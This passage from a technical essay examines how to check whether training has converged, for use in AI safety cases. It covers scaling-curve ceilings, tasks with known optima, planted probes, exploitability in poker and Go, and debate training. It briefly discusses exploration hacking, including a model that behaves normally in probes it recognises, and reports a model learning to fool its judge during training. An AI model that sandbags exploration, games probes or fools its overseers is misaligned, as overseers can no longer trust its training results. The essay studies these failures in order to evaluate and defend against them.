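| ScaleRL with larger batches | 0.645 |
| ScaleRL with longer responses | 0.645 |
| ScaleRL with a larger model | 0.710 |

Each problem has a correct answer, so a perfect solver would score 1 if the answer key had no mistakes. The highest ceiling in the table is 0.29 below that, so a theorem about the optimal policy would not apply to any of these runs, even if they trained forever.

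The curve also cannot show why a recipe has a particular ceiling. A model that was exploration hacking would presumably level off just as smoothly at a lower pass rate.

Some runs broke down before they reached a ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of responses hit the length limit, and performance then fell and did not recover without intervention. The sigmoid can only rise, so it cannot predict a collapse. Its asymptote also applies only to the problems on which performance was measured. With smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while the held-out pass rate was still improving.

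### Fitting a ceiling too early

Shen and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably identify a sigmoid's ceiling until the run is long enough to reach it. The formula shows why. When C is far below M, it is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/M)^B.

Doubling the total gain A − R₀ has almost no effect on this part of the curve if M rises to match. For example, take two runs with B = 1 that start at a pass rate of 0.20. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches half its gain at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 1.00 and does so at 20,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, their pass rates are 0.236 and 0.238, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rates are 0.564 and 0.867.

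Shen and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. Performance levelled off within the available compute only for the smallest models in this comparison, which had 20 million parameters. The fitted ceilings of ten such runs ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. The researchers estimate that finding the ceilings of larger models would take about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

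For most runs they therefore fitted a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute, and used it to predict the pass rate at a given amount of compute. The typical error was about 0.02 when they predicted a run left out of the fit, and rose to about 0.05 when they left out every run of the largest model size. They warn that the straight line is only a local approximation and is not evidence that improvement continues without limit.

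In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with the straight line. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems alone and, in a separate run, on mathematics and coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the sigmoid both fitted well and were often nearly identical. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The model trained on both subjects levelled off, and the sigmoid did better on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and AIME), the planning benchmark ACPBench, and the average score. The straight line increasingly overestimated that model's performance. Forecasts were generally reliable for mathematics but less so for coding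 and planning.

The formulas have very different limits. When both are fitted to the 2024 AIME scores of the model trained on both subjects, the sigmoid levels off at 0.466, while the straight line reaches a perfect 1.0 at about 1.3 million GPU-hours. The sigmoid explains 98.7% of the variation in the fitted scores and the line 98.1%, so the quality of the fit gives little reason to prefer either.

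Many of the fitted ceilings were also unstable. For the model trained only on mathematics, the ceiling on MATH500 was exactly 1.0, the highest value the fitting program allowed. For the model trained on both subjects, the ceiling on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, and 0.380 when they counted training steps. They conclude that the fitted values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

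They also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. In a simplified model of training, they prove that a sigmoid and a straight line both approximate the same learning curve over a short enough stretch, with an error that shrinks roughly as the square of the stretch's width. A developer should therefore expect either formula to fit well, so a good fit is not evidence of a ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues' successful forecasts are compatible with these results because most of their curves had already started to flatten before the forecast began. But a developer cannot wait until a run has made 90% of its gain, because calculating that percentage requires knowing the ceiling.

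### Checking an extrapolation

The most direct check is to hold back the later measurements. The developer chooses the formula and the starting point of the fit, fits the curve to the early part of the run, and only then compares it with the rest. Both reinforcement learning studies did this over roughly a doubling of compute. A doubling is a weak test for a loss that falls slowly. In the three-point example, even a tenfold increase would hardly distinguish a limit of 1.75 from a limit of zero. A successful test supports forecasts only about as far ahead as the held-back points reach, which is always short of the limit.

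The developer should also fit rival formulas, including at least one with no floor or ceiling. If several formulas pass the test on later points, the developer should report the full range of limits they imply. Changing the fitting range and the measure of compute can show that a fit is fragile, as it did when the power law's asymptote moved from 1.0 to 0.74. If a fitted asymptote lies at the edge of the range the fitting program allows, the data did not determine it.

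An interval for the asymptote should cover more than the scatter of points around one curve. Repeating whole training runs with new seeds shows how much chance affects the asymptote. Bootstrapping shows how much the estimate depends on individual measurements, if each refit starts from scratch. A search like Mlodozeniec and Frei's finds other curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. For a safety case, the developer should then use the end of the interval that makes the gap largest, either the lowest plausible loss or the highest plausible pass rate. If a curve with no floor is still plausible, all of the measured loss could be excess.

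Results from other recipes can correct an estimate that is too optimistic. If any model's loss on the same test data is below the fitted floor, the floor is too high. If another recipe's pass rate exceeds the fitted ceiling, the ceiling is a limit of the original recipe, not of the task.

None of these checks can detect a change that has not yet begun. In the parity task, for example, the loss stays at 1 bit until the network uses all three secret positions. Fitting any of these formulas to that plateau would give a limit of about 1 bit with a very narrow interval, although the lowest possible loss is zero.

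## Testing on tasks whose optimum is known exactly

In the parity task, the error in the fitted limit is obvious only because whoever wrote the task knows that the lowest possible loss is zero. More generally, researchers who write the random process that generates their data can often calculate the ideal predictor's loss. They can then subtract it from the model's loss to get the excess loss, and check any diagnostic against that.

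The known optimum can be above zero. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) uses parity questions whose answers each depend on two bits at fixed positions. A model that can read only the first part of the input has to guess whenever the answer depends on a later bit. If this happens for 30% of the questions, the lowest possible loss for any such model is 0.3 bits per question.

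### Guessing a hidden one-to-one mapping

A *bijection* pairs each number from 1 to V with a different number from the same set. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small networks on sequences that each reveal a new random bijection one pair at a time. The network sees the first number of a pair and predicts the second. At the k-th pair, k − 1 outputs are already taken and the other V − k + 1 are equally likely. The ideal predictor therefore has an entropy, which is also its expected loss, of

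H(k) = log₂(V − k + 1) bits.

With four numbers, the lowest possible losses are 2, 1.585, 1 and 0 bits. Suppose that after two pairs a model gives a probability of 0.48 to each remaining output and 0.02 to each used one. Its loss is −log₂ 0.48, or 1.059 bits, so its excess loss is 0.059 bits.

The experiment used 20 numbers, which allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections, far too many to memorize. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.67 million parameters for 150,000 steps, with new bijections in every batch. On 2,000 held-out bijections, the entropy of the model's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

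A model can have the right entropy but the wrong probabilities. For example, when two outputs are left, a model that splits its probability evenly between two used outputs has the correct entropy of 1 bit but is always wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions, and reported an average KL divergence of 0.00082 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.027. These figures are inconsistent, because Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to at most 0.020 for that divergence. The paper's figures for its next task have the same problem, so presumably one of the two measures is mislabeled. Even if the divergence is right, the bound on forbidden acts would allow the model to name a used output in up to about one prediction in 1,200.

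The second task uses *hidden Markov models*, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Each sequence starts with a description of a new process, and a standard recursion gives the exact probabilities. On sequences of 20 symbols, the training length, a transformer tuned for the task had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits. At 50 symbols the error was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times as large. A variant with no attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50. A developer who tested only at the training length would have thought both models were close to ideal.

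On a third task, linear regression with random weights, a transformer ended up 0.034 nats from the exact prediction. In the fourth, the network must recall which target was paired with a given cue. Agarwal and colleagues also trained three other architectures: Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it in a way that depends on the input; the LSTM, an older recurrent network; and a plain feed-forward network (MLP).

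| Architecture | Bijection, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The exact optimum shows how far each network fell short, but not why. The transformer in this table had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden Markov models, about 650 times that of the tuned transformer. The two had almost the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues accept that better initialization might also narrow the gaps for the other architectures.

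### Excess loss by model size and sequence length

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured the gap on a wider range of tasks. In the simplest, each sequence records flips of a coin with a new, unknown bias. The ideal predictor is given the distribution of biases but not the current coin's bias. If every bias is equally likely, the ideal probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.6 after two heads and a tail. If the bias is always either 0.2 or 0.8, the ideal probability after the same flips is 0.68. Two-layer transformers learned both rules, with an average divergence from the ideal of about 0.00001 bits per prediction.

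A harder task has 16 symbols. Each stands for a pair of values, one with two options and one with eight, which change independently. A secret code assigns pairs to symbols and is different in every sequence. To compute the exact prediction, Feder and Urbanke averaged over all 259,459,200 distinct codes, weighting each by how well it explained the sequence so far. The table gives the excess loss over this exact prediction after 1,024 symbols for two training runs.

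| Layers | Training sequences | Excess loss, run 1 (bits) | Excess loss, run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 25.6 million | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 6.4 million | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 25.6 million | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 0.0024 | 0.0018 |

The eight-layer models were much further from the optimum in the middle of a sequence. After 256 symbols their excess loss was 0.025 and 0.022 bits, probably because many codes were still plausible and averaging over them is the hardest part to imitate. The excess added up to 9.6 and 8.5 bits over the whole sequence, which is so large that it places almost no limit on what the models do over that length.

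In another task, a table of probabilities determines how 64 symbols follow one another, and each row is a distorted copy of one hidden list of preferences. The *source depth* sets the strength of the distortion, and at depth 0 all rows are the same. For most sequence lengths, Feder and Urbanke had to compute the ideal prediction partly by random sampling, with a numerical error of at most 0.0017 bits at the lengths below. Each cell gives the excess loss in bits for runs 1 and 2.

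| Source depth | 2 layers, 64 symbols | 8 layers, 64 symbols | 8 layers, 256 symbols | 8 layers, 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.217, 0.220 | 0.0065, 0.0034 | 0.0047, 0.0030 | 0.0041, 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.115, 0.121 | 0.0066, 0.0005 | 0.0051, 0.0013 | 0.0024, 0.0032 |
| 4 | 0.012, 0.023 | 0.0026, 0.0037 | 0.0032, 0.0026 | 0.0033, 0.0014 |
| 8 | 0.089, 0.082 | −0.0017, 0.0028 | 0.0008, −0.0010 | 0.0016, 0.0042 |

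A few values are negative because the ideal predictor is best on average over all depths, not at each one, and because the measurements contain sampling error. The eight-layer models had four times as much training data as the two-layer ones, so the extra layers alone may not account for the improvement. In a related task whose rows have no common list of preferences, four-layer models were still up to 0.028 bits above the optimum after 1,024 symbols.

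### Checking the diagnostics against the true gap

Feder and Urbanke's results for the secret-code task can be used to test several of the usual signs of convergence.

Four times as much training lowered the loss of the two-layer models by only about 0.014 bits, leaving it above the optimum by six times that amount.

*Agreement between runs.* The first two-layer runs ended within 0.01 bits of each other, and both were about 0.1 bits above the optimum.

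Feder and Urbanke attribute the two-layer plateau to the model's limited capacity, but their four-layer results weaken that explanation. Run 1 also barely improved with more training, from 0.071 to 0.069 bits, but run 2 reached 0.019 bits with the same architecture and amount of data. At least 0.050 bits of run 1's gap therefore came from something other than capacity. The longer two-layer and four-layer runs did all their extra training at a tenth of the peak learning rate, which may have limited their improvement.

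*Extrapolation.* The three model sizes trained on 25.6 million sequences have roughly 0.5, 3.4 and 26 million parameters. Fitting a power law with a constant term to run 2 puts the limit about 0.003 bits below the true optimum, which no model can reach. This error is cautious because it overstates how far the models are from the optimum, but it is larger than the eight-layer model's actual gap. In run 1, the improvement from the second size to the third was three times the improvement from the first to the second, so no such curve fits.

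These are only a handful of runs, and the eight-layer models used a different learning rate schedule. Still, a developer who relied on diminishing returns or on agreement between the two-layer runs would have stopped too early. Researchers could also test the gradient norm and the local learning coefficient by logging them alongside the true gap.

A tiny average gap is also weak evidence of how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. The coin model trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 was almost perfect on such coins. But when Feder and Urbanke switched the bias from 0.2 to 0.8 partway through a sequence, the model's average loss differed from the ideal predictor's by up to 0.17 bits, thousands of times its usual divergence. The model happened to do better than the ideal predictor there, but a safety argument that relied on the two behaving alike would have failed.

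### Reinforcement learning with a known best return

In most reinforcement learning benchmarks, nobody knows the highest possible *return* (total reward), so a developer can see that one algorithm beats another but not whether either is close to the best. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated the optimal return exactly for 155 environments, a collection they named BRIDGE. They used shortened Atari games, levels from the Procgen games and small grid worlds, all without randomness, and calculated each optimum from a program's list of every reachable state.

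They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 and DQN in 117. In 36 environments, neither did.

PPO succeeded much more often in environments where a simple rule is optimal. The rule is to score each action by the average return if every later move is random, and always take the action with the highest score. It is optimal in 104 of the environments, and PPO solved 80 of those but only 15 of the other 51. However, checking whether the rule is optimal requires the complete list of states, which no one could make for a language model's environment. Success in BRIDGE is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an algorithm can succeed in a game without randomness by memorizing one sequence of moves.

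Newer benchmarks start from the answer. In *converse optimality*, the designer chooses the optimal policy and its cost first and then constructs an environment in which they are optimal. For example, let the state be a number s, let an action a change it to s + a, and charge s² + 2a² at each step. The designer wants the lowest possible total cost to be 2s². The cost of one step plus the lowest cost from the next state is

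s² + 2a² + 2(s + a)² = 2s² + (2a + s)².

The last term is never negative and is zero when a = −s/2, so that action is optimal and the lowest total cost is 2s², as intended. A learned policy that always chose a = −0.4s would have a total cost of 2.0625s², about 3% above the optimum.

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) extends the construction to systems with random noise. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, used it to compare five common algorithms on simulated robot arms and vehicles. On arms with random starting positions, TD3 came closest to the optimum. When the starting position was fixed, PPO was closest by a wide margin and TD3 did badly. PPO was also close to the optimum on vehicles that respond to commands with a delay, while the other four remained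 far from it. An algorithm's distance from the optimum on one kind of task is therefore poor evidence about its distance on another.

Ouerdane and colleagues also report an earlier experiment on 160 generated control problems, half solved with PPO using the Adam optimizer and half with PPO using a variant, RAdam. The variance of the gap was about 2.6 times as large with one optimizer as with the other, which an average over problems would not have shown.

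The comparison is fair only if the optimal policy uses the same information as the learner. If the learner observes only part of the state, it may be unable to match a policy that observes all of it, however long it trains. The same problem arises in the secret-code task, where a predictor given the code in advance would save 27.5 bits over 1,024 predictions. No amount of training could give a transformer that advantage.

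### What carries over to large models

Like large language models, most of the networks in the prediction experiments are transformers that learn to predict the next token with cross-entropy and AdamW. If a training recipe stalls on a simple task that another run of the same size can solve, the developer can't assume that the recipe always converges. That is probably the most useful thing such experiments can show about larger models.

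Success on these tasks is harder to generalize to large models. Feder and Urbanke's largest model has 26 million parameters, and their largest vocabulary has 64 symbols. They drew every training sequence fresh from a source they had defined, whereas the text used to train a large model has an unknown distribution and includes repeats. Large models also go through several stages of training with different objectives, and a small gap after one stage does not show that the gap will be small after the next.

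Agarwal and colleagues argue that a model that fails at exact inference on these tasks cannot perform exact inference in natural language. That claim seems too strong, given how much two transformers of nearly the same size differed. The researchers leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text develop similar mechanisms.

Even a network that matches the ideal predictor for its training tasks can do badly on other tasks. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on one fixed code and tested it on sequences with shuffled symbols. They calculated that, even with unlimited text, the loss of the ideal predictor for the training task would stay 2.24 bits above that of a predictor given the new source. The transformer's loss was 2.31 bits above after 1,024 symbols, so it did badly because it closely matched the ideal predictor for its training task.

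A network may also handle new tasks differently from the ones it trained on. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on fixed lists of tasks, such as predicting the rolls of particular biased dice. On listed tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian predictor choosing among the list. On new tasks, networks trained on enough variety relied on running statistics, such as how often each face had come up, and stored them in a largely separate part of their internal activity. A gap measured on the listed tasks would not test the method used on new ones. Yan and colleagues found some parallels in 12 pretrained language models, but ordinary text has no exact posterior to compare those models with.

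### Planting a known task in a real run

A developer could avoid some of these problems by putting a task with a known optimum into the training data of the large model itself:

1. Choose random processes whose ideal predictions can be computed, at several levels of difficulty.
2. Mix sequences from them into the training data as a small share of the total. Start each with a reserved marker, so the model doesn't have to work out what kind of text it is reading.
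3. At each checkpoint, measure the loss on new sequences and subtract the ideal predictor's loss.

This *planted probe* would use the real architecture, optimizer and schedule, and would compete with everything else the model is learning. The amount of extra training looks manageable, since Feder and Urbanke's longest runs used about 26 billion tokens, or 0.26% of a ten-trillion-token run. The developer could also plant similar tasks at different frequencies, say one sequence in a thousand and one in a million, to see how much larger the gap is for rare material.

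No published study appears to have tried this in a large model's training run. Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) make the closest proposal in *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*. They trained a separate model with the architecture of GPT-2 small on sequences from a random process with a chosen entropy. They then changed how much randomness the model used when generating text, and compared the effect, only qualitatively, with that of the same change in the ordinary GPT-2. Under their protocol, a finding transfers only if it also holds in the real model. Agarwal and colleagues name controlled tasks inside natural-language data as a next challenge.

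A planted probe would give only a lower bound on the excess loss of the whole run. If the probe makes up 0.1% of the tokens and the model is 0.01 bits above the optimum on it, the probe contributes 0.00001 bits to the average excess loss, and the gap on the other 99.9% could be any size. A large gap on the probe would be strong evidence that training had not converged, but a small one would show only that the run could learn that kind of task.

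In reinforcement learning, the probe could be an environment where the best strategy is known but the model rarely tries it at first. If training never found that strategy, the developer would know exploration had failed at least once. But a model that was exploration hacking could explore normally in the probe and still avoid particular strategies elsewhere, especially if it could tell which tasks were probes.

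## Games: measuring the distance from equilibrium

Debate training has no fixed optimum, because each player's score depends on its opponent. The limit in the debate safety case is an equilibrium, so the developer has to measure how much either player could still gain by changing its own policy.

### Best responses and exploitability

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the first player's average payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. In a *zero-sum* game, the second player's payoff is −J. A *best response* to a policy is a reply that earns as much as possible against it. By switching to a best response, the first player would gain max J(π₁′, π₂) − J(π₁, π₂), where the maximum runs over all policies π₁′. The second player would gain J(π₁, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′). The *duality gap* is the sum of these gains:

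duality gap = max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′).

Neither player's gain can be negative, so a duality gap of 0.01 means that neither can gain more than 0.01. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) defines *exploitability* as half the duality gap. Exploitability is the average payoff of an opponent who always plays a best response and takes each seat half the time.

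Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1 per game, so paper is the best response. If both players use the 40-30-30 policy, the duality gap is 0.2 and the exploitability is 0.1.

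In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy averages zero against itself, including one that always plays rock and would lose every game to paper. An even score in self-play is therefore no evidence of equilibrium, however long it lasts.

Simple self-play can also cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each policy in the cycle is as exploitable as a policy can be, but their average, which plays each move a third of the time, is the equilibrium. To deploy the average, the developer would have to pick one of the saved checkpoints at random before each game. Many convergence theorems for games are about such an average. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this *average-iterate* convergence from *last-iterate* convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches equilibrium. A developer who deploys the final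 checkpoint needs a last-iterate theorem.

### Poker and a human lifetime of play

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a nearly unbeatable strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a game that people play competitively. It is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and it has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The algorithm, CFR+, plays against itself and keeps a running total of each action's *regret* at each decision point. Regret is roughly how much more the action would have earned than the strategy did. CFR+ then chooses actions with positive regret more often. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines.

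Before they could call the game solved, they had to decide how much exploitability was acceptable. They imagined someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and who always makes the best possible reply. That is about 61 million games. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds (the big blind is the game's unit of stakes), so the player's average result over a lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,320,000. One time in twenty, the average falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value:

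1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game.

If the strategy's exploitability is below this threshold, even a perfect opponent has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing a lifetime of play without a profit. Bowling and colleagues rounded the threshold to one thousandth of a big blind per game, and their strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths.

That figure is guaranteed because they computed the best response exactly instead of training an opponent to look for one. They also checked the program on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies. The same computation puts the dealer's advantage under perfect play between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game. The width of that range is the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability.

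The threshold depends on the stakes and the amount of play, not on how far the computation got, so anyone could set it before the computation starts. A developer can use the same approach but would need to calculate a new number, because a program that played 10,000 such lifetimes would need an exploitability 100 times lower to pass the same test. A safety case would also have to base its threshold on the harm that the remaining errors could do, rather than on whether an opponent would notice them.

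### Exact measurements of trained networks

CFR+ stores a table of numbers covering every decision point, which is impossible for a game played in free text. Neural networks do not need such a table, but their convergence is much harder to check. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games small enough to search completely. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million *information states*, which are situations as seen by the player about to move.

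They also ran several table-based algorithms on the four board games for 512 iterations. Fictitious play repeatedly computes a best response to the average of its past policies, and its exploitability provably converges to zero. CFR, the predecessor of CFR+, has the same guarantee. Discounted CFR gives less weight to early regrets. In the "abrupt" games, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn.

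| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

The theorem for fictitious play applies equally to all four games, but it can't be used to predict how much exploitability will differ between them. After the same number of iterations, fictitious play's exploitability was about a million times higher in three of the games than in Dark Hex.

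Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms for neural networks in 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Three general-purpose *policy gradient* methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions according to their rewards, did best. They matched or beat algorithms designed to have convergence guarantees in games. Many researchers had believed that such general methods fail in games with hidden information.

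Even the better networks were far from equilibrium. After 10 million steps, one policy gradient method had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, over a hundred times what discounted CFR reached. In preliminary experiments with longer training, exploitability kept falling for every algorithm.

The policy gradient methods did best with a bonus for randomness of 0.05 to 0.2, but popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. A developer who kept the default would probably get a more exploitable policy and could not detect this from the even self-play score. Chance also affected the results of PSRO, one of the specially designed algorithms, which found an exact equilibrium of Dark Hex with some random seeds but not with others under the same settings.

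### What a trained opponent can prove

For larger games, researchers usually replace the exact best response with an opponent trained against a frozen copy of the policy, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Whatever the opponent gains is a lower bound on what a best response would gain. If the opponent gains nothing, there may be no winning reply, or training may have failed to find one.

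Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much such a search misses in games with a known exact answer. Their opponents combined a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and found between 86% and 97% of the true gain in two small games. In a much larger poker game, Timbers and colleagues tested three deliberately bad strategies and compared their method with *local best response*, an older search that relies on a hand-written poker rule.

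| Strategy under test | Share found by trained opponent | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Choose at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the possible gain against a strategy that the other method exploited almost fully. Running both and keeping the larger gain would give a much better bound than either alone. But these strategies are about as simple as a strategy can be, and a search could miss far more of the gain against a subtler one.

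Matches between existing players are a weaker test, because neither player has trained to exploit the other. In a small poker game, a strong player beat a weak one by 0.72 per game, while a best response would have won about 2.4.

### Go programs that lost to weaker players

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, had trained mainly by self-play for the equivalent of over 15,000 GPU-days and played far better than any human professional. Some researchers expected a program this strong to be hard to exploit, since self-play should already have found the easy exploits. Another argument was that in games like Go, rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as skill increases.

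In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against frozen copies of KataGo. The first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It took 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained another opponent, which learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, this opponent won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

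If the players alternate colours, an opponent's 97% win rate against KataGo means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94, on a scale where 1 means losing every game. Yet the opponents that beat KataGo lose to human amateurs. After thousands of GPU-days of self-play and a long record of wins, KataGo was still vulnerable to an attack that amateurs can learn to defend against.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defences. One came from KataGo's developer, who had started some self-play games from positions that featured the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, so a test against only that adversary would have given a perfect result. When Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, using 8% of the compute that the defence had used, it won 92% of its games.

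Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had already trained against. But a new adversary, which started from an early checkpoint and had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against the final KataGo at a superhuman level of search. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo.

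The intermediate rounds give direct evidence that a system can be exploitable even when an adversary trained against it does badly. Three of the adversaries did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, so those versions looked more robust than the rest. But the last adversary beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries got stuck in training and that the three versions were no more robust than the final one.

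Replacing KataGo's network with one that had a different architecture did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces its own style of play gets little incentive to explore others and can settle at a local equilibrium. The debate safety case has to rule out the same failure in debate, whereas Go has far simpler rules and a reliable way to decide who won.

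After a failed search, a developer can still make a limited claim, such as "no opponent trained with up to 10% of the model's own compute gained more than 0.02 per game". The claim is stronger if it rests on several searches with different starting points and methods. Stating the amount of compute also adds information that exploitability leaves out. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one hidden weakness and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, but the first is much harder to beat.

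### Duality gaps in preference games

Some methods for training language models turn human preferences into a game. Two policies each answer a prompt, and a model of human preferences gives the probability that people would prefer the first policy's answer. At equilibrium, a policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

A policy at equilibrium may have to mix its answers. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that always gives answer A loses two thirds of its comparisons to a rival that always gives C. If the payoff is the win rate minus a half, the rival gains 1/6 and the duality gap is twice that, or 1/3. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has a gap of zero.

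A small duality gap formally certifies that a policy is close to equilibrium, as Cai, Zhao and colleagues note. A small estimate of the gap does not guarantee this if it relies on a trained or sampled rival, because a better rival may exist.

Many of these methods also include a KL penalty with weight τ, which keeps both policies close to a reference model. If one policy π is frozen, its rival then faces the KL-penalized problem whose optimum has a known formula, with the win rate against π as the reward. The rival's possible gain is τ times the KL divergence of π from that best response. The game is symmetric, so both players have the same possible gain and

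duality gap = 2τ KL(π‖best response to π).

To compute this divergence exactly, the developer again needs ln Z, with all the difficulties of estimating it.

A gap of zero does not guarantee good behaviour. If 51% of users prefer answer A to every alternative, a model that always gives A is at equilibrium, and the other 49% never get the answer they want. This is true even if A is flattering but false. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that even when users can choose among k answers from such a model, its guaranteed win rate against a single rival answer can stay at about one half. They also construct policies that keep the answers diverse and so guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1), or 75% for three answers.

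### What debate training has achieved so far

In a debate, a fallible judge sets the payoffs. An experiment can therefore fail because the players are far from equilibrium, or because they are close to an equilibrium where the judge rewards the wrong behaviour.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran one of the largest tests in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. As "Alice", the model wrote a solution, and as "Bob", it criticized that solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. During debate training, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement. For comparison, they trained one model with the same judge but no critic, and another with rewards based directly on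 the answer key.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key. The steadiness is probably more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and has to rely on training to settle at a good accuracy.

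The result depended on a 150-word limit on Bob's critiques. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Such a run could be very close to an equilibrium and still be useless. A best-response test would correctly show that Alice had no better reply, but that would not be evidence that her answers were good.

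The steady curves in the main experiment do not measure exploitability, and they could reflect slow learning rather than convergence. Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate by a factor of four to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

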